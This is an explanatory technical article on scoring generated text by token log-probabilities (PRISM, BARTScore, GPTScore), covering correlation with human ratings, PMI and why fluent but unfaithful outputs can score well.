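# Scoring generated text by token likelihood: GPTScore, BARTScore and the problem of fluent but wrong outputs

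## How generated text is scored automatically

Automatic evaluation uses a computer program, called a metric, to score the quality of a summary, translation or other text that a language model has written. Human readers still set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer comparing dozens of versions of a system cannot send them every output. One family of metrics scores a text by the probabilities a language model assigns to its words, so text that is more predictable to the model scores higher. BARTScore and GPTScore are the best-known members of this family.

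### Source, hypothesis and reference

The hypothesis is the text that a metric scores. The source is the text or data that a system used to generate the hypothesis, and a reference is a text that a person wrote as an example of a good output.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from summarisation. The source is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. The reference is the article's one-sentence introduction, written by a journalist. The hypotheses are summaries generated by several systems. One reads "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is correct. Another incorrectly describes the winner as Nigel Goldsmith, leader of the party UKIP, who has already been elected mayor.

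The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest among translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano". The hypothesis is "I don't speak Spanish!", while a reference would read "We don't speak Italian".

A reference-based metric compares the hypothesis with a reference, and sometimes also with the source. A reference-free metric doesn't need a reference, so it can be used on new material. References also have faults. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) wanted a set of summaries containing only information from their source articles. They had to edit roughly 90% of the reference summaries they used for BBC articles, mostly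 to remove details that were true but absent from the article.

### Fluency and faithfulness

Generated text can be fluent, meaning well formed and natural to read, without being faithful, meaning that the source supports everything it says. If a company's accounts show a 12% fall in profit, the summary "Profit rose by 12% last year" is fluent but unfaithful, because it reports a rise. The summary "Profit it fell 12% in year last" is faithful, but its grammar is wrong.

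People can grade fluency and faithfulness separately. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate summaries of news articles on both, calling faithfulness "consistency". One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave one summary 4.7 out of 5 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency; among other errors, it says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". They gave another, which says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera", 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowd workers who rated the same texts hardly separated the two qualities, giving the first summary 3.4 for both and the second 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

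Faithfulness is a relation between a hypothesis and its source, so a true statement can be unfaithful. Tam and colleagues define a faithful summary as one whose content a reader can infer from the document alone. Maynez and colleagues call unsupported content a hallucination and distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, such as by calling a mayoral candidate a former mayor. Content that is absent from the source, such as the name Nigel in one summary, is an extrinsic hallucination. In their study of 500 articles, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong. The systems they tested date from 2020 or earlier, so these error rates do not show how current models perform.

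Translation researchers have made a similar distinction since the 1960s. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traces it from "intelligibility" and "fidelity" in a 1966 American report to "fluency" and "adequacy" in government evaluations in the 1990s. Adequacy is slightly stricter than faithfulness, because it also takes into account what a translation leaves out. In the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the word "Lehrerin" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is faithful, since the source supports every word of it, but it omits the teacher's gender. "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd.

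Flamich and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a "translator" that ignores its input and prints a random passage of good English, which is perfectly natural but has no value as a translation. They prove that, among the best achievable systems, making the output more natural makes it less accurate in nearly every realistic case, and they conclude that one number cannot describe a translation system. Some developers now grade the two qualities separately. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, describes a judge that averages separate scores for fluency and adequacy. This average agreed slightly better with human raters than a single overall grade did.

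### Tokens, log-probabilities and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. To score an existing text, a program feeds it to a model, called the scoring model, and records the probability the model assigns to each token in the text.

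If the scoring model gives the four tokens of "Profit fell last year" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of the sentence is their product, 0.004. Such products shrink towards zero as a text gets longer, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the natural logarithms are −2.30, −1.61, −0.92 and −0.69, and their sum is −5.52. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. The likelihood score of the sentence is either the sum or the mean per token, −1.38.

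Perplexity is the same information turned upside down:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

The example's perplexity is exp(1.38), or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model.

### Families of metric

Word-overlap metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, count the words or strings of characters that the hypothesis shares with a reference. Embedding-based metrics, such as BERTScore, turn the tokens of both texts into vectors (lists of numbers that reflect how a word is used in context) and measure how closely the vectors match. Trained metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks fitted to human ratings. Entailment-based metrics check whether each sentence of the hypothesis follows from the source. A prompted judge is a general-purpose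 language model that receives the texts with written instructions and outputs a grade or a preference as text.

Likelihood metrics score a text directly from its log-probabilities. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, describe the underlying assumption that the better a text is, the more likely a model should be to generate it. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places plain perplexity under the same assumption.

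Likelihood is easier to accept as a measure of fluency than of faithfulness. A model trained on a lot of text should assign a garbled sentence a low probability, and Flamich and colleagues list a language model's log-probability for a translation, computed without the source, among the established measures of naturalness. Giving the scoring model the source as well might make the score reflect meaning, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. Maynez and colleagues remarked in 2020 that a system can generate text that is inconsistent with its input and still has a reasonable log-likelihood. This leaves open, for every metric in this family, what a high likelihood score shows about the meaning of the text.

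### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing it with something they trust more, usually human ratings. This is called meta-evaluation. In translation, the ratings often come from experts who mark each error in a text and usually subtract one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Human ratings are noisy. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, so even a very good metric will disagree with any one annotator much of the time.

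The most common test of a metric is how well its scores correlate with human grades. In a small example, people grade four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a likelihood metric gives them mean log-probabilities of −3.0, −2.0, −2.5 and −0.5. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.84. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks instead of raw scores, and it is 0.80 because the metric swaps the second and third summaries. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of summaries. The metric orders five of the six pairs as people do and reverses one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. All three coefficients run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relation of the kind the coefficient measures. As a rough guide to real values, *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) cites about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries and above 0.9 for trained metrics on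 translation between well-resourced languages.

Pearson's coefficient is sensitive to outliers, so one terrible system that every metric scores low can raise a metric's correlation even if that metric cannot rank the other systems. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients penalise a metric heavily for swapping two systems that are almost equally good. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason WMT moved to Pearson's for comparing systems in 2014.

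The correlation also depends on how the scores are grouped. The SummEval data hold summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. A researcher can compute the correlation in four ways: over all 1,600 summaries; across the 16 systems for each article, then averaged over articles; across the 100 articles for each system, then averaged over systems; or across the 16 systems' average scores. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined these four groupings with the three coefficients. On SummEval, no two of the twelve combinations ranked the metrics the same way. A statement that a metric "correlates at 0.5 with human judgement" is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the grouping and the coefficient.

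Many users of a metric only want to know which of two systems is better, so the metric should be tested on how well it ranks whole systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do. Soft pairwise accuracy refines this by accounting for how clear each difference is. For each pair, a statistical test gives a degree of confidence that the first system beats the second, once from the human ratings and once from the metric's scores. Soft pairwise accuracy is one minus the average gap between these two confidence values.

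Ranking systems is easier than scoring single texts, because errors on individual texts partly cancel out in the average. The Tencent team reproduce results from the 2026 WMT contest for eight language directions. On single segments (in this contest, passages of several sentences), a prompted judge built on the model Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 on a variant of Pearson's coefficient, compared with 0.610 for COMET and 0.496 for BERTScore. On whole systems, the three were much closer, with soft pairwise accuracies of 0.924, 0.862 and 0.858. The team's list includes neither BARTScore nor GPTScore. The ranking of metric families also varies between contests. In the 2025 contest, which used different texts and a different measure for segments, Lavie and colleagues found prompted judges ahead on systems but behind chrF and BERTScore on segments.

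The choice of systems can also decide which metric wins. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split the human error scores of translation systems into an adequacy part and a fluency part and compute

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

across the systems in a test. If β is near 1, the systems differ mainly in adequacy, the overall human ranking follows adequacy, and metrics that are sensitive to adequacy look best. If β is near 0, fluency decides. This bears directly on likelihood metrics. Among systems that differ mostly in fluency, a metric with no grip on meaning could still agree well with human raters, and the correlation would give no hint of the defect.

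Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing a metric on pairs with a known answer. Each pair consists of two hypotheses for the same source, one right and one wrong in a known way, and the researcher counts how often the metric gives the right one the higher score. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Tam and colleagues built over 3,500 such pairs from news articles, each with a faithful and an unfaithful summary. The WMT contest includes similar "challenge sets", and in 2025 these showed that current metrics still give too high a score to fluent text unrelated to the source. However, somebody has to choose the errors, and a metric may do better or worse on the errors that systems make in ordinary use.

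A metric can rank systems well and still fail to recognise the correct translation in certain cases. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested COMETKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference. It reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 87.7% when ranking speech-translation systems. But when the speaker's stress, intonation or pauses determined which of two translations was correct, it chose the correct one 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. COMETKiwi works from a transcript, which contains none of these cues.

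## How a likelihood score is computed

Likelihood metrics differ in the language model they use and in the text they give it, but they share one calculation. For a hypothesis made of the tokens h₁ to hₘ and a conditioning text c, the score is

score = Σₜ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, c)

where the sum runs over all m tokens. The term p(…) is the probability that the scoring model gives to token hₜ after processing c and the earlier tokens of the hypothesis. The weight wₜ lets a researcher count some tokens more heavily than others. The conditioning text c may be the source, a reference, or either of these with written instructions around it. If c is empty, the score only measures how predictable the hypothesis is as a piece of language.

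During this calculation, the program feeds the scoring model the tokens of the hypothesis instead of the tokens the model would have generated, a procedure called forced decoding.

### PRISM: a translation model as paraphraser

*Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) applied this calculation to translation. Its metric, PRISM (short for "probability is the metric"), measures how probable a translation is as a paraphrase of a reference. For example, if the reference is "Hello world" and the hypothesis is "Hi world", the model gives "Hi" a probability of 0.3 and then "world" 0.6.

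On this view, the best possible hypothesis is an exact copy of the reference, so the scoring model should give a copy the highest probability. An ordinary paraphrase model is unsuitable because it is trained to change the wording. Thompson and Post instead trained a translation model with about 745 million parameters on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. They then used it to "translate" from a language into itself, such as from Czech into Czech, which it had never done in training. When generating freely, the model mostly copied its input, which is what they wanted for scoring, though it would make the model poor at producing varied paraphrases.

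The table gives token-by-token results for several versions of one sentence. The reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." For each version, the table shows the mean log-probability given this reference and the score on a sentence-level form of BLEU, the word-overlap metric.

| Hypothesis | Mean log-probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | −0.13 | 100.0 |
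| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 70.8 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 |

The sentence with the wrong city shares more words with the reference than the correct paraphrase with "attended" does, so BLEU scores it far higher. PRISM ranks the paraphrase above it. The model gives "Berlin" a log-probability of −10.34, or about 1 in 31,000, whereas "Madrid" in the exact copy gets −0.10, or about 90%. However, PRISM gives its lowest score to the last sentence, which has the right city and tense but lacks "to" and "the". PRISM penalises wrong meaning and bad grammar on the same scale, and in this example the two missing words lower the score more than the wrong city does.

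Thompson and Post also noticed an asymmetry. The model penalised a hypothesis that added information to the reference more harshly than one that left information out. They therefore scored in both directions and took the average:

Prism-ref = ½ · mean log p(hypothesis | reference) + ½ · mean log p(reference | hypothesis)

Since the model can translate, it can also score a hypothesis against the source text, without a reference translation. This version, Prism-src, uses only the mean log-probability of the hypothesis given the source.

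### BARTScore: one pre-trained model, four directions

PRISM needs a model trained for the purpose, and it measures quality by sameness of meaning. That standard doesn't suit summaries, which leave out most of the article. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) adapted the approach to such cases by using BART, a publicly available model with an encoder that reads an input text and a decoder that predicts an output text one token at a time. BART's developers originally trained it to restore passages they had deliberately corrupted.

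BARTScore uses the formula above with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring very common words such as "the", giving rare words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability, but none of these did better than equal weights.

A user of BARTScore chooses which text to score and which text to condition on. Yuan and colleagues describe four options and name them after what they are supposed to measure.

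| Direction | What the model scores | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Source to hypothesis ("faithfulness") | The hypothesis, given the source | Factuality and relevance; also coherence and fluency |
| Reference to hypothesis ("precision") | The hypothesis, given the reference | Whether the reference supports what the hypothesis contains |
| Hypothesis to reference ("recall") | The reference, given the hypothesis | How much of the reference's content the hypothesis covers |
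| Both reference directions ("F score") | Each text, given the other | Overall overlap in meaning, as in translation |

Precision and recall can differ for the same pair of sentences. In an invented example, the reference is "Profit fell 12 percent in March and the company cut 200 jobs", and the hypothesis is "Profit fell 12 percent in March". The precision score should be high because every word of the hypothesis is easy to predict from the reference. For recall, the model has to predict "cut 200 jobs" from a sentence that doesn't mention jobs, so those tokens should get low probabilities. The F score is the arithmetic mean of the two, which is the same calculation as Prism-ref with a different model.

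Yuan and colleagues chose the scoring direction for each dataset according to how people had rated its texts. They used the recall direction where raters had counted how many facts from a reference appeared in a summary. They used the F score for translation and for sentences generated from structured data, and source to hypothesis for factuality, coherence and fluency. A summary therefore gets the same score for factuality as for fluency, because the inputs and the calculation are identical. The name "faithfulness" describes what the score is meant to reflect, but the calculation does not separate faithfulness from fluency.

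#### Fine-tuning and added phrases

Restoring corrupted passages is not the same task as summarising or paraphrasing, so Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of BART with further training:

- BARTScore-CNN uses a BART model that other developers had already fine-tuned on CNNDM, a collection of news articles with summaries. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a narrower set of examples.
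- BARTScore-CNN-Para starts from that model and continues with 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases. The extra training took less than an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

Neither version learns from human quality ratings, but fine-tuning changes which text the model scores as probable. A model fine-tuned on news summaries should assign higher probability to text that resembles those summaries, both in style and in how it relates to the article.

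A less demanding adjustment is to insert a short phrase that leads into the expected text. Yuan and colleagues started with "in summary" for summaries and "in other words" for comparisons with a reference, then collected 70 variants of the first and 34 of the second from a thesaurus website. For summaries and text from structured data, they scored each hypothesis with every phrase and averaged the results. For translation they used only "Such as" because it had worked best on data from an earlier year, though there is no obvious reason why it should help in judging a translation.

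### GPTScore: an instruction in front of the text

BARTScore offers a few directions and a few fine-tuned models, so it has no setting for other qualities, such as whether a reply is interesting. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) adds a written description of the desired quality to the conditioning text. The paper tested 19 models from the GPT-3, GPT-2, OPT and Flan-T5 families, with between 80 million and 175 billion parameters, but did not test ChatGPT or GPT-4.

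To score the fluency of a summary with GPTScore, a user proceeds as follows.

1. Describe the task. For summarisation, this is an instruction to generate a summary of the text that follows.
2. Define the aspect, meaning the quality of interest. Fu and colleagues define fluency with the question "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?"
3. Combine the two in a template with slots for the source and the hypothesis.
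4. Optionally, put a few worked examples in front, each consisting of a source and a good hypothesis in the same layout.
5. Fill the slots and run the scoring model once over the whole text.
6. Read off the log-probabilities of the hypothesis tokens and combine them with the formula. The program discards the probabilities of the tokens in the instruction and the source.

The full fluency prompt, as Fu, Ng and colleagues (2024) print it in the conference version of the paper, is:

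> Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {Text} Tl;dr {Summary}

The article replaces {Text} and the hypothesis replaces {Summary}. "Tl;dr" stands for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a short summary on the web. Fu and colleagues took this part of the prompt from an example that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. In the 2023 version, the list of prompts in the appendix includes the slot for the article, but the main text omits it, so anyone who copied the prompt from the main text would be scoring the summary without its source.

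The prompts for other qualities of a summary have the same structure. To score factual consistency, the user replaces "a fluent and grammatical summary" with "factually consistent summary". To compare a hypothesis with a reference, the user instructs the model to rewrite the text and puts "In other words" between the reference and the hypothesis. Fu and colleagues use this form for translation, where the source is in another language, and for text generated from structured data, whose format would be hard for the scoring model to process.

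In GPTScore, the model outputs only next-token probabilities, which show how likely the summary is to come after an instruction of this kind. A prompted judge, by contrast, writes a grade. The GPTScore model never answers the question in step 2, which doesn't appear in the finished prompt because the template turns it into the adjectives "fluent and grammatical". The word "fluent" can affect the score only by shifting the token probabilities, and whether it shifts them much, and in the right way, has to be tested.

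The prompts for dialogue differ from the others. They contain a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, followed by the options yes and no, the conversation, and the words "Answer: Yes." The reply being evaluated is part of the conditioning text, and the score presumably reflects how probable the answer "Yes" is. The template supplies the answer, so the model doesn't choose one, but this is still much closer to a prompted judge than the other prompts are. The results for dialogue therefore don't show how well the probability of a text itself measures its quality.

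GPTScore also requires log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, not only for text that the model generates. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a function that performs the same operation, scoring only the final part of a prompt given everything before it. According to its documentation page, UK AISI's *Perplexity*, the function works with only two of the services that Inspect can connect to, vLLM (a program for running models on one's own machines) and Amazon's SageMaker. Many users of commercial models therefore can't compute this kind of score.

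### A worked calculation

Suppose that a company has published its results, and a system summarises them as "The company's profit fell 12 percent in March." Counting "'s" and the full stop separately, the hypothesis has ten tokens. The following numbers are invented. Given the prompt and the source, the scoring model assigns "fell" a log-probability of −0.2 and each of the other nine tokens −0.3. Then

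sum = 9 × (−0.3) + (−0.2) = −2.9

mean = −2.9 / 10 = −0.29

A log-probability of −0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 74%, and −0.2 to about 82%. The mean of −0.29 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.34, so the sentence was highly predictable under the model. The calculation has no separate step for checking the 12 percent figure against the accounts, so the source can affect the score only through the ten probabilities.

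#### Sum or mean

Whether to use the sum or the mean matters when hypotheses differ in length. If the summary had another five tokens, each at −0.3, the sum would fall from −2.9 to −4.4, while the mean would barely change, from −0.29 to −0.293. The longer summary would get a worse sum only because it is longer. EleutherAI's note *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes the same bias in multiple-choice tests, where scoring by the sum tends to favor shorter answers.

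Choosing between the mean and the sum can also reverse a ranking. In the PRISM example, the sentence with the wrong tense ("will go") has a better mean log-probability than the sentence with the wrong city ("Berlin"), −0.99 against −1.06. But it is one token longer, and its sum is slightly worse, −11.89 against −11.69.

Thompson and Post define both the sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities and use the mean. Yuan and colleagues define BARTScore as a weighted sum in which every token has equal weight, which could be read as a plain sum with weights of 1. However, their released script, *bart_score.py*, averages the negative log-probabilities over the tokens in the scored text and reverses the sign. BARTScore in practice is therefore a mean, in which each of the m tokens has a weight of 1/m. Fu and colleagues give the same formula for GPTScore and also weight all tokens equally, which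 fits either a sum or a mean. Anyone who reimplements GPTScore from the formula has to choose between them and should report the choice.

In its recall direction, BARTScore computes the likelihood of the reference given each hypothesis. With one reference, the number of scored tokens is constant, so summing and averaging the token log-probabilities rank the hypotheses identically.

The mean also has a weakness, which EleutherAI describes in general terms, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total log-probability, −6, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into twelve. Their means are then −0.6 and −0.5. Mean scores from different scoring models are therefore not comparable, and a score of −0.5 has no meaning without the name of the model.

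Unless the user specifies another model, the BARTScore script loads the version of BART fine-tuned on news summaries, so a paper that reports "BARTScore" with default settings is probably reporting BARTScore-CNN. The script also cuts off every text after 1,024 tokens. If a summary draws on the end of a long article, the scoring model may not receive the passage that supports it.

### The case for using probabilities

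Likelihood scoring needs no human quality ratings. Trained metrics such as COMET learn from thousands of such ratings, which don't exist for many languages and subjects. PRISM learned from translated sentences, which are far more plentiful, and one model covers 39 languages. PRISM required a large training run, and two versions of BARTScore had extra training on summaries or paraphrases, so the common description of these methods as "training-free" is imprecise. GPTScore and the basic version of BARTScore use existing models without further training, although a GPTScore user may put a few examples in the prompt.

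Yuan and colleagues' main argument is that BARTScore uses more of what a pre-trained model has learned than embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore do. Those metrics discard the model's final layer, which turns its internal vectors into word predictions, and use the model for a task unlike the one it was trained on. BARTScore keeps the whole model, adds no new parameters, and uses the model to predict one text from another, as its training prepared it to do. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the model's knowledge concerns faithfulness, since a model also needs to learn grammar, style and common phrases to predict text well.

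Fu and colleagues stress GPTScore's flexibility most. They object that BARTScore needs fine-tuning to perform better, which is expensive and hard to do for each task and subject. To measure a new quality with GPTScore, a user writes a new definition. Their experiments cover 22 aspects, including whether a chatbot is likeable and whether it recovers from its mistakes. They report that GPTScore agreed with human ratings better than fine-tuned BARTScore did in many of the tests.

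A scoring model does not always have to be better at the task than the systems it scores. Thompson and Post found that PRISM, when given a reference to condition on, could rank translation systems that were substantially better translators than its own model. Recognising that a sentence matches a good answer is easier than producing the answer. PRISM's scores were clearly less accurate when the model had only the source.

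All of these arguments rest on the assumption behind every likelihood metric, that better text is more probable. BARTScore and GPTScore support this assumption by comparing scores with human ratings rather than deriving it from how language models learn, so the case for it is only as strong as those comparisons.

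## Why a probable sentence can be a false one

The assumption that better text is more probable can fail even when the scoring model has the whole source in its input. A simple calculation with the token log-probabilities that the score adds together shows why.

### What the score is made of

Let s be the source and h the hypothesis. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log-probability of the hypothesis with the source minus its log-probability without the source:

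PMI(h, s) = log p(h | s) − log p(h)

Moving one term to the other side gives

log p(h | s) = log p(h) + PMI(h, s)

This holds for every scoring model because it only rearranges a definition. The left side is the likelihood score, summed over tokens. The first term on the right measures how predictable the hypothesis is on its own. Only the PMI term depends on the source, so the first term is higher for common wording even when the source contradicts it. A false hypothesis scores higher than a true one if its advantage in the first term is larger than its disadvantage in PMI. Tam and colleagues count this as one of the two main faults of log-likelihood as a measure of consistency; the other is that it favors short texts.

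Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) model the probability of a sentence in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* as depending on both how common its message is and whether its grammar is correct. A common message can outweigh a grammatical error. For example, the language model GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. A false claim of a familiar kind can therefore start with an advantage over a true claim of an unusual kind.

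How often a claim appears in text is also not a reliable sign of whether it is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) point to reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what people write down. They cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

### One wrong word among ten

An error in a single word may affect only one token. If it lowers that token's log-probability by d and the other tokens keep theirs, the sum of the log-probabilities falls by d, but the mean over T tokens falls by only d/T.

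The summary "The company's profit fell 12 percent in March", from the worked calculation above, had ten tokens and a mean of −0.29. Suppose another system writes "rose" instead of "fell", and the scoring model gives "rose" a log-probability of −5.0, or about 0.7%. The nine other tokens stay at −0.3. Then

sum = 9 × (−0.3) + (−5.0) = −7.7

mean = −7.7 / 10 = −0.77

The error lowers the total log-likelihood by d = 4.8 and the mean by 0.48. In a summary of 100 tokens, the same error would lower the mean by 0.048.

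A third system writes "March shaved twelve hundredths off the company's profit." This is true but oddly worded. The model gives each of its ten tokens −1.2, or about 30%, so its mean is −1.2 and it scores below the false sentence, at −0.77. None of its words is nearly as improbable as "rose", but the odd wording lowers the score at every token, while the error does so only once. Using the sum wouldn't help, since −12 is also worse than −7.7.

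So the score catches the error when the two sentences are nearly identical, because "fell" scores much higher than "rose", but it can miss the same error when the wordings differ. The PRISM example in the previous section shows this pattern with real numbers, since two missing function words lowered the sentence's score more than the wrong city did.

Hu and colleagues found something similar for grammar, using about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When a grammatical and an ungrammatical English sentence differed only slightly, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence would outscore a random ungrammatical one was never above 75%, either for the raw log-probability or for four adjusted versions. The gap is modest and concerns grammar rather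 than faithfulness, but the reason they give applies to both. A probability comparison isolates one property only if the two texts are alike in everything else that affects probability.

### Subtracting the probability of the wording

An obvious repair is to subtract the first term of the decomposition and keep the PMI. This requires running the scoring model a second time, without the source. Suppose that without the source the two conventional sentences have a mean of −2.0 and the odd one has −3.5. All the numbers in the table are invented.

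| Hypothesis | True? | Mean with source | Mean without source | PMI per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's profit fell 12 percent in March. | Yes | −0.29 | −2.0 | 1.71 |
| The company's profit rose 12 percent in March. | No | −0.77 | −2.0 | 1.23 |
| March shaved twelve hundredths off the company's profit. | Yes | −1.2 | −3.5 | 2.3 |

The last two sentences have now swapped places, and the false one comes last. In the plain score, its conventional wording gave it an advantage of 1.5 per token, which outweighed its disadvantage of 1.07 in PMI.

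PMI can also be written the other way round, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition*:

PMI(h, s) = log p(s | h) − log p(s)

The second term is constant for a given source, so PMI ranks hypotheses by how probable they make the source. BARTScore's recall direction already ranks hypotheses by their PMI with the reference, because it scores the reference, whose own log-probability is the same for every hypothesis. Common wording has an advantage in the directions where the model scores the hypothesis.

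PMI depends on an estimate of p(h). Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates "vary wildly", because models don't learn to predict short excerpts without context and many correct answers are rare on the web. They therefore keep a little context that identifies the task. For a question that begins "The bar closed because", they subtract the log-probability of the answer given only the word "because". In a GPTScore prompt, the equivalent would be to remove only the article and keep the instruction and "Tl;dr".

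Another difficulty is that the first and third sentences in the table say the same thing, but the oddly worded one has a much higher PMI. A rare phrase has a very low probability without the source, so its probability can increase more when the source makes it predictable. The increase is largest for a passage copied from the source, and Tam and colleagues suspect that PMI favours copied text even more than plain log-likelihood does.

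PMI is also low for statements that would fit many sources. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make this point about multiple-choice tests in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, where an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low PMI. Similarly, "The company has published its results" is faithful to thousands of reports but would get a low PMI with each.

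PMI therefore measures how informative a hypothesis is about the source, which is close to faithfulness but not the same. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses mutual information, the average of PMI over many pairs of a hypothesis and a reference. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting the hypotheses, for example by padding or polishing them, cannot increase this average unless the rewriter has extra information about the references.

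The guarantee applies to the true mutual information, but a metric uses only a model's estimate of it. If the estimate is never off by more than ε for any kind of rewriting, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. Xu and colleagues warn that ε may be large for text unlike what the model usually processes. Mutual information also doesn't measure truth. A rule that swapped "rose" and "fell" in every summary would leave it unchanged, because anyone who knew the rule could undo the swap.

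### Many ways to say one thing

A model's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1. If a fact can be expressed in many ways, each version gets only part of that fact's probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

In an invented example, a company's profit fell, and a model gives a 90% probability to summaries saying that it fell and 10% to summaries saying that it rose. There are twenty equally likely ways to say that it fell, so each gets 4.5%, a log-probability of −3.10. There is only one way to say that it rose, so that sentence gets the full 10%, or −2.30. The false sentence therefore scores higher than any of the true ones, even though the model considers a true summary nine times as likely as a false one.

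Holtzman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada", but scores "Canada" higher if the correct option reads "U.S. of A." Small changes in detail can also shift the score. As a reason why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less probable. When the researchers instead scored "the bar closed" after each reason, both versions gave about −12.

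They then reversed every question in COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, in this way, so that the scored text was the same for every option. They concluded that surface form competition was the main reason plain likelihood had done worse than PMI. Their figures support this less clearly than the examples do. PMI beat plain likelihood on the original questions for seven of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. But reversing the questions improved plain likelihood's accuracy for only four of the eight, and lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest. Competition between wordings certainly affects individual answers, but this experiment doesn't establish how many errors it causes.

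Wiegreffe and colleagues derived a condition under which competition among synonyms for probability cannot change a model's choice. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". The researchers reduced the share of questions that this competition could have affected to 5% or less by showing instruction-tuned models the answer options and two worked examples.

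Free text has no such protection. In the profit example, the false sentence has a probability of about 0.00045 (the exponential of −7.7) and the odd true one about 0.000006. More than 99.9% of the probability lies on other texts, so the condition is far from met.

In principle, a metric could add up the probabilities of all the texts that share a meaning. Wagner and Abend discuss this approach and its limits. Someone has to decide which texts are equivalent, and it's unclear, for instance, whether "probably heads" belongs with "heads". Longer texts are even harder to group because each can describe many events.

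### What averaging repairs and what it spoils

Summing log-probabilities can strongly penalize longer texts. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), the correlation between a text's length and its total log-probability was negative on every task, and close to −1 on one of them. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) mention an extreme case in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. In machine translation, the most probable output is often an empty string, which contains no false statement but is useless.

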